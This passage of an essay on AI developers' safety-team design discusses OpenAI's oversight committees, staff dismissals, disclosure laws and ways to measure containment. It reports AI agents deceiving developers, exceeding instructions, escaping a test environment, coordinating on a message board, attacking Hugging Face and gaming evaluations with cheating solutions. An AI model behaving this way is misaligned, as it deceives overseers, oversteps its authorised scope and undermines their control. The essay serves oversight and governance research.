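Under these rules, a biology unit could be responsible for biological risk without approving its own work. Before a release, it would write the threat model, test the model and build the filters. A separate checking group would rerun some of the tests, attack the filters with its own methods and speak directly to the evaluators. The group would need to see failed and abandoned tests as well as the unit's summary, because otherwise the unit could influence the conclusion by choosing what to share. The unit and the checking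 group would both report to whoever decides on releases. If they disagreed, the release would wait until that person had given written reasons for going ahead, and the board's committee would receive both reports.

Staffing a separate checking group would leave fewer evaluators in the problem-focused units. In the imaginary company with 60 safety staff, each of the four units had three evaluators. Taking one from each would create a checking group of four and leave two in each unit. The checkers would cover every danger, so the company would have recreated a small functional evaluation team beside its problem-focused units. They might be too few to match a unit's knowledge of biology, but they could at least check whether its tests gave the same results when repeated.

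A company can also make a safety team responsible for a danger that other people control. If the head of research decides to train a model with much better knowledge of virology, the biology unit has to deal with the consequences without having had any say in the decision. The unit shares control only if it can delay training or a release, or take the dispute to somebody who can.

### Where OpenAI's committees fit

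OpenAI already separates some of these roles. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report on what a new model can do. If the model's capabilities make safeguards necessary, the group also receives a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

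A biology leader and their staff could prepare the evidence on biology for both reports. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, would then act as the second line. It would be less effective in that role if its members also ran research or products, because they would be checking activities they are responsible for. The framework lets the group test a unit's account by asking outside experts for an opinion on the evidence.

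Under the framework, the group should also aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This makes sense if the choice is between repairing one filter and withdrawing a whole product, but it could make members reluctant to propose a long delay when the evidence is unclear. A biology leader who thought a release was too dangerous would have to persuade the group and then the leadership, or hope that the board intervened.

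The board committee has more formal independence. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, would chair it, and that it could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general went further by allowing the committee to require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds for release. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could request delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release.

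The directors still rely on the company for most of what they know. According to the 2024 announcement, OpenAI's leaders brief the directors on safety evaluations for major releases, and the directors also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. Without that contact, they would hear about a dispute between the biology leader and management only from management. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to connect them more closely. The company was trying to combine closely connected teams with an independent board.

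OpenAI cancelled a major release two months after it merged safety with research. In late September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions.

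The cancellation is good evidence that a company can still stop a launch when its safety staff are part of research. It is weaker evidence about how much power those staff have. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Stopping a model that exceeded its instructions was also unusually easy to justify two months after agents had attacked Hugging Face. And outsiders can't tell from the cancellation how often managers had turned down earlier requests for a delay.

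The reasons for the cancellation, deception and exceeding instructions, fit poorly with problem-focused units because they don't clearly belong to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement, the three subjects for which OpenAI said it had leaders. The *Preparedness Framework* mentions deception under "Undermining Safeguards", a research category that the company reviews periodically but doesn't have to measure for every release. It was therefore useful to have a head of safety responsible for every kind of danger, regardless of what the three leaders had noticed.

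### Robinson's criticism and the disputed dismissals

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, did not think rules were the main problem. He also wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed.

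According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argues that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. At OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

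OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Pusateri added that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The cancellation of Astra a few days earlier supports this. Robinson could accept Pusateri's claim and still object that the company was relying on late tests to catch problems that more careful planning would have prevented.

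Robinson's criticism applies to both designs. He wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. Even a checking group with an independent reporting line would have too little time if it received the final model three days before launch. A company could guarantee the group a minimum review period, perhaps ten working days, that nobody in charge of the launch may shorten. Robinson doubted that companies would make enough changes unprompted, and thought that stronger incentives had to come from outside.

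Safety staff also need to know that an objection won't cost them their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not identify the information.

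The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies firing them over safety or for speaking out, and says it can't do its work without a high degree of trust.

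The published facts don't settle who is right. A developer has to protect its technical secrets, some of which could help attackers. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose such secrets, but thought the type of information was crucial. Passing on the design of an unreleased model would be a serious breach under almost any policy. But if the researchers gave METR evidence it needed for its investigation, the dismissals would look much worse.

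Colleagues who stayed have to guess what information they may share. The three dismissed employees said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company had good grounds for dismissing them, because an evaluator deciding whether to send METR a worrying result knows only that three people lost their jobs after a dispute over information. The effect would be worst for the staff who work with outside checkers, and independent assurance depends on those staff.

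Neither grouping staff by problem nor grouping them by function would have protected the three. Professional standards for internal auditors offer partial protection by giving the board a say in removing the head of internal audit. A developer could extend this by having its board's safety committee review the dismissal of anyone who checks risks or works with outside evaluators, before the dismissal takes effect. The committee could examine the evidence in confidence, so the company could justify its decision without publishing its secrets. Directors would find it much harder to notice a small raise or a poor ranking, the less visible penalties that worried Boeing's reviewers.

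## What evidence would show which design works better?

Before a developer reorganises its safety staff, it should write down what it expects each design to improve. Otherwise it can afterwards pick whichever figure favours the design it chose.

Supporters of problem-focused units expect fewer handovers, so these units should contain trouble sooner after the first sign and turn failed tests into working safeguards faster. They should also leave fewer known risks without an owner. In functional teams, evaluators work together, so they should test different dangers in comparable ways, know more about testing, and build each tool only once.

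Both sets of predictions could be true. The developer would then have to decide how much consistency to give up to get repairs, say, a week earlier.

| Prediction | Measure | Records needed | How staff could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem units contain trouble sooner | Hours from the first sign anyone noticed to the end of the activity | Times of alerts, messages and shutdowns, including alerts that staff dismissed | Start the clock late or stop it early |
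| Problem units repair safeguards sooner | Days from a failed test to a passed retest | A log of every test and the safeguard it used | Log the failure only when a fix is ready, or retest with easier questions |
| Problem units leave fewer risks unowned | Share of known risks with an owner who knows about the job and has authority to act | A list of risks, and interviews with the owners | Put a name beside everything, or drop awkward risks from the list |
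| Functional teams use more consistent methods | Agreement between evaluators who score the same test results separately | Two independent scores for a sample of tests | Agree on the answers beforehand |
| Functional teams have deeper expertise | Share of deliberately planted flaws that evaluators find | Models and filters with weaknesses known only to the examiner | Prepare for the flaws used last time |
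| Functional teams duplicate less work | Hours spent building tools that another team already had | Code and time records | Give the second tool a different name and purpose |

Measured time to containment depends on the starting event, and the choice of that event can change the result more than a reorganisation would. In the Hugging Face incident, containment came one day after the alert of 19 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about 55 days after staff first saw the agents' message board. According to OpenAI, agents posted their first message on 12 May and first wrote a file to the software service on 20 April, 91 days before containment.

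This period consists of detection time, from the start of the activity until a person notices it, and response time, from then until containment. Detection depends heavily on monitoring software, which a company can improve under either design, so response time is the better test of how the company organises its staff.

The end date is also debatable. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the same family of models, but they found and stopped another on 29 July. Someone outside the teams should therefore set the definitions in advance and apply them to both designs.

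A comparison should report the slowest cases as well as the median, because the median can hide the cases that matter most. If a company contains nine problems in two days each and a tenth in 55 days, the median is two days. A warning that neither of two teams takes responsibility for will usually be among the slowest cases.

A comparison should measure speed and quality together. A biology unit could halve its repair time by accepting weaker filters, so someone who didn't build the filter should retest it. Less duplication isn't always better, because a second team that repeats an evaluation may catch the first team's mistake.

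### Why counting incidents misleads

The number of incidents recorded under each design depends on how hard people look for them, so comparing counts, though simpler, can mislead. If 40 incidents happened in a year under functional teams that detected 30 percent of them, the teams would record 12. If only 20 happened under problem units that detected 80 percent, the units would record 16 and look worse, despite having half as many incidents.

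English regulators face a similar difficulty when they use incident reports to assess hospital safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns et al., 2015) examined whether hospitals that report more incidents are safer than those that report fewer. That question makes sense only because a high count could be a sign of safety. At OpenAI, letting any employee refer suspected misbehaviour to the safety teams should raise the number of reports even if the models' behaviour doesn't change.

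The models also change while a company reorganises its teams. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small-scale "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. If a company reorganised that spring and had more incidents in the autumn, it might blame the reorganisation for an increase caused by newer models.

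Use of agents also grows. If agents work twice as many hours after a reorganisation, an unchanged number of incidents means the rate per hour has halved. Dividing incidents by hours of agent work corrects for this, but an hour spent on a hacking test is riskier than an hour spent on a spreadsheet, so the mix of tasks before and after the reorganisation also has to be similar.

### How many incidents a fair comparison needs

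Even if detection, models and use were identical, chance alone could make two designs' incident counts differ. Statisticians often describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. A design that averages 46 incidents would typically produce between about 39 and 53.

Suppose one design has an expected count of μ₁ and the other of μ₂, over the same amount of exposure. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever its mean, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level adds a factor of 1.96, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference adds 0.84. The comparison therefore needs

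√μ₁ − √μ₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.71 ≈ 1.98.

If the better design halves the number of incidents, μ₂ is μ₁/2 and the left side is 0.293 × √μ₁. This gives μ₁ ≈ 46 and μ₂ ≈ 23, and detecting a smaller improvement would require far more incidents.

| Reduction in incidents | Expected incidents under the worse design | Expected incidents under the better design |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 25% | 219 | 164 |
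| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 |

The last row is the most discouraging, because the more cautious estimate for problem-oriented policing was a reduction of around 10 percent. A developer that recorded one comparable incident a month under its old design would need almost four years of records to reach 46 incidents, and as long again under the new design. By then it would have replaced its models several times.

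The largest public collection of comparable incidents, METR's May 2026 report, documented 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, fewer than the 69 this calculation requires. If two designs with equal exposure had produced those 44 cases, and one design were twice as safe as the other, a test would have had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the difference.

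The 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* came from very unequal exposure. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

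METR collected the cases to learn what agents do, and they serve that purpose well. For example, twenty-five cases combined overreach with deception, but agents did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs in any of them. The cases are not a basis for ranking companies, let alone designs, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four participants.

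Incidents also tend to cluster. After one agent found a way out of OpenAI's test environment, others could read about it on the message board, so their escapes weren't independent. If clustering makes the variance three times the mean, the comparison needs three times as many incidents, or 138 and 69.

Repair times are more promising because each finding contributes a duration rather than just adding one to a count. Repair times often vary widely. If a typical repair takes ten days and about two-thirds take between four and 27, detecting a halving of the typical time with the same power and significance level would take only about 33 findings under each design. A developer that tests models continuously could collect that many in months, though several findings with the same underlying cause should count as one.

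### Changing one danger at a time

A developer could move its risk domains into problem units one by one, in random order, and compare those that had moved with those still waiting. This would give weaker evidence than the studies of Norway's welfare offices and Microsoft's Vista, because a frontier developer has only three or four risk domains to compare. Norway had hundreds of offices, which also opened in stages, and the Vista study could compare a great many program files.

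Four domains can be arranged in 24 possible orders. If the design made no difference, the order that best fitted the results would still come up by chance one time in 24, or 4.2 percent of the time, so even a perfect result would barely pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Three domains have only six possible orders, so a perfect result would occur by chance 17 percent of the time. Two companies with three domains each could lower this to 2.8 percent if they agreed to run the same study, because there would be 36 combinations of orders.

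The domains still waiting to be reorganised are also an imperfect control group. When the biology evaluators leave the functional team, the people testing for cyber risk lose colleagues who used to help them. Cyber testing may then get worse, which would make the new biology unit look better than it is.

A company that has already reorganised one domain can still compare it with the domains it left alone. Suppose biology repairs used to take 20 days and now take 12, while cyber repairs, still handled by functional teams, went from 20 days to 16. Biology repairs became eight days faster, but four of those days probably came from something that helped both domains, such as better software. The remaining four days are the estimated effect of the new unit.

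That subtraction works only if biology and cyber would have improved at the same pace without the change, which is unlikely if a new model's abilities grow unevenly. Companies may also start with a domain that has just had an unusually bad year, much as police forces tend to start projects where crime has recently been high. Choosing the order at random removes this second problem, and a longer record from before the change reduces it.

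### Staged incidents

Exercises could compare the two designs without the long wait for real incidents. Organisers could randomly assign evaluators, safeguard engineers, monitoring staff and incident responders to problem units or functional teams for a week. Both groups would receive the same fictional clues, such as a strange file in one system and an unexplained connection in another. The staff would then swap designs and get a new case of similar difficulty.

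The advantage is that the organisers know exactly when the first clue appeared and what it meant. They can record who saw it, whom they told, and when someone with the authority to stop the test did so. They can also check whether staff meet targets such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for assessing severe alerts.

But people in an exercise expect trouble. The Hugging Face warnings failed to reach the right people over several weeks, while most staff had other work, and a one-week drill can't reproduce that. Temporary teams also haven't had the months that a biology unit is supposed to spend learning its subject together, so the exercise tests communication much better than expertise.

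Unannounced tests would come closer to normal conditions. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its technical controls work. A company could test its staff similarly by leaving a harmless but suspicious note on a shared service and timing how long a report takes to reach someone who can act. Staff should treat every warning as real and learn only afterwards which ones were planted, or they may start to assume that real alerts are drills.

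### An experiment with AI teams

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment of this general kind with AI agents as the staff. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, all using Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

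The experiment measured which of two conflicting goals the agents gave up. No program could both treat 95 percent of the sepsis patients and meet the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445 per patient. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program and couldn't message one another. Each combination of model and team design typically had about 30 runs.

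On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and five points or less on the remaining two.

Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap by 84 percent, to about 4 points.

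Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system or requiring coders to pass concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

This result supports naming an owner with real authority. A company can do that without regrouping anyone, since the other coders in the experiment kept their separate parts. The result provides little evidence about regrouping, because no team in the experiment was organised by problem. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were mostly smaller, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

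The study is at most suggestive about human staff. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so they probably shared blind spots. They had no careers to protect and no colleagues from earlier projects to call. They were also trained to follow instructions closely, which may make them less likely than an experienced engineer to interfere in someone else's work. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. A higher safety score also partly reflects treating more patients at greater cost, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a different balance.

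Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, including studies of bystanders in emergencies, so their experiment is a useful template for one with human staff. It also applies directly to any safety work that a developer hands to teams of agents.

### Following findings to their fix

An auditor could gather useful evidence without changing anyone's job by drawing a random sample of the past year's evaluation findings and following each one forward, noting who received it, how long it waited at each handover, and whether it led to a working safeguard. Unlike an investigation that works backwards from a disaster, a random sample includes findings that staff dealt with properly.

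If ten of 50 sampled findings never reached a working fix, the true share is probably between 11 and 33 percent. A sample of that size can show that a company has a problem, but it is too small to compare designs. Distinguishing a 20 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one would take about 200 findings from each design.

The audit could still test the explanation behind each design. In a functional organisation, findings should mostly get stuck between evaluators and safeguard engineers. In one organised by problem, they should get stuck when they concern two units or need a specialist who works elsewhere. If most findings were waiting for a decision from one overworked executive, switching to either design would not help much.

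Near misses deserve slower, more detailed reviews. After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that companies keep systematic logs of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or at least review these investigations. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff.

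Most of METR's questions are about the models, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour. A review of team design would use the interviews to find out what each person knew at the time and whom they thought they should tell. It should also choose cases by a fixed rule, such as every fifth near miss above a given severity, because cases chosen for being interesting can't show how often a type of failure occurs.

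Reviewers will disagree about whether a different structure would have prevented a near miss. Two of them could judge each case separately, without knowing which design the company's executives prefer, and publish how often they agreed. If they rarely agreed, the company would know not to rely on their judgements.

### What disclosure laws will reveal

New laws will give governments some of the records these studies need, but the public will get fewer of them. The laws require nearly the same incident reports in three American states.

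| Rules | Dates in an incident report | Explanation in the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Date of the incident | A short, plain statement and the reasons it qualifies | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York | Date of the incident | The same | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois | Date of the incident | The same | An anonymised summary and, from 2028, a redacted annual audit |
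| EU code of practice | Start and end dates | The chain of events, root causes and related near misses | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. If a model attacked another company, causing no injuries and less than a billion dollars of damage, the attack would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Slow repairs and risks that no team owns don't count. Companies must report incidents within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) observed that the law stops short of full public visibility.

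California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first incident summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary must combine incidents and leave out names, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a company or to a way of organising staff. Developers must also publish their approach to "internal governance practices", which could include a description of their teams, but the law doesn't require one.

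New York's law takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that companies will have 72 hours to report and that their reports are also exempt from public disclosure.

Illinois goes furthest in letting outsiders examine companies' internal practices. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether a large developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. Under an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors were to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" in charge of compliance, which comes close to assessing who is responsible for a risk and what they may decide. However, the developer publishes the audit report with redactions, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that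 no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The law also does not require the auditor to trace a sample of findings through to their fixes.

Companies that sign the European code agree to give the EU's AI Office the most useful incident data: the chain of events that led to a serious incident, an analysis of its causes, and patterns such as near misses that may be connected to it (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office could use the chain of events to work out response times, although companies are required to give the date the incident started, not the date of the first warning. The Office can also request records of key decisions about risk. Outside researchers would not automatically receive any of this.

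New York's regulator may add reporting requirements without a new law. It could ask each developer when staff first noticed a problem, when they contained it, and when the company made any change to how it groups its safety staff. These dates would reveal no trade secrets, and after a few years they would allow at least a rough comparison of the two designs. Companies would have an incentive to record the first date as late as possible, so an auditor would need to check it against the original alerts and messages.
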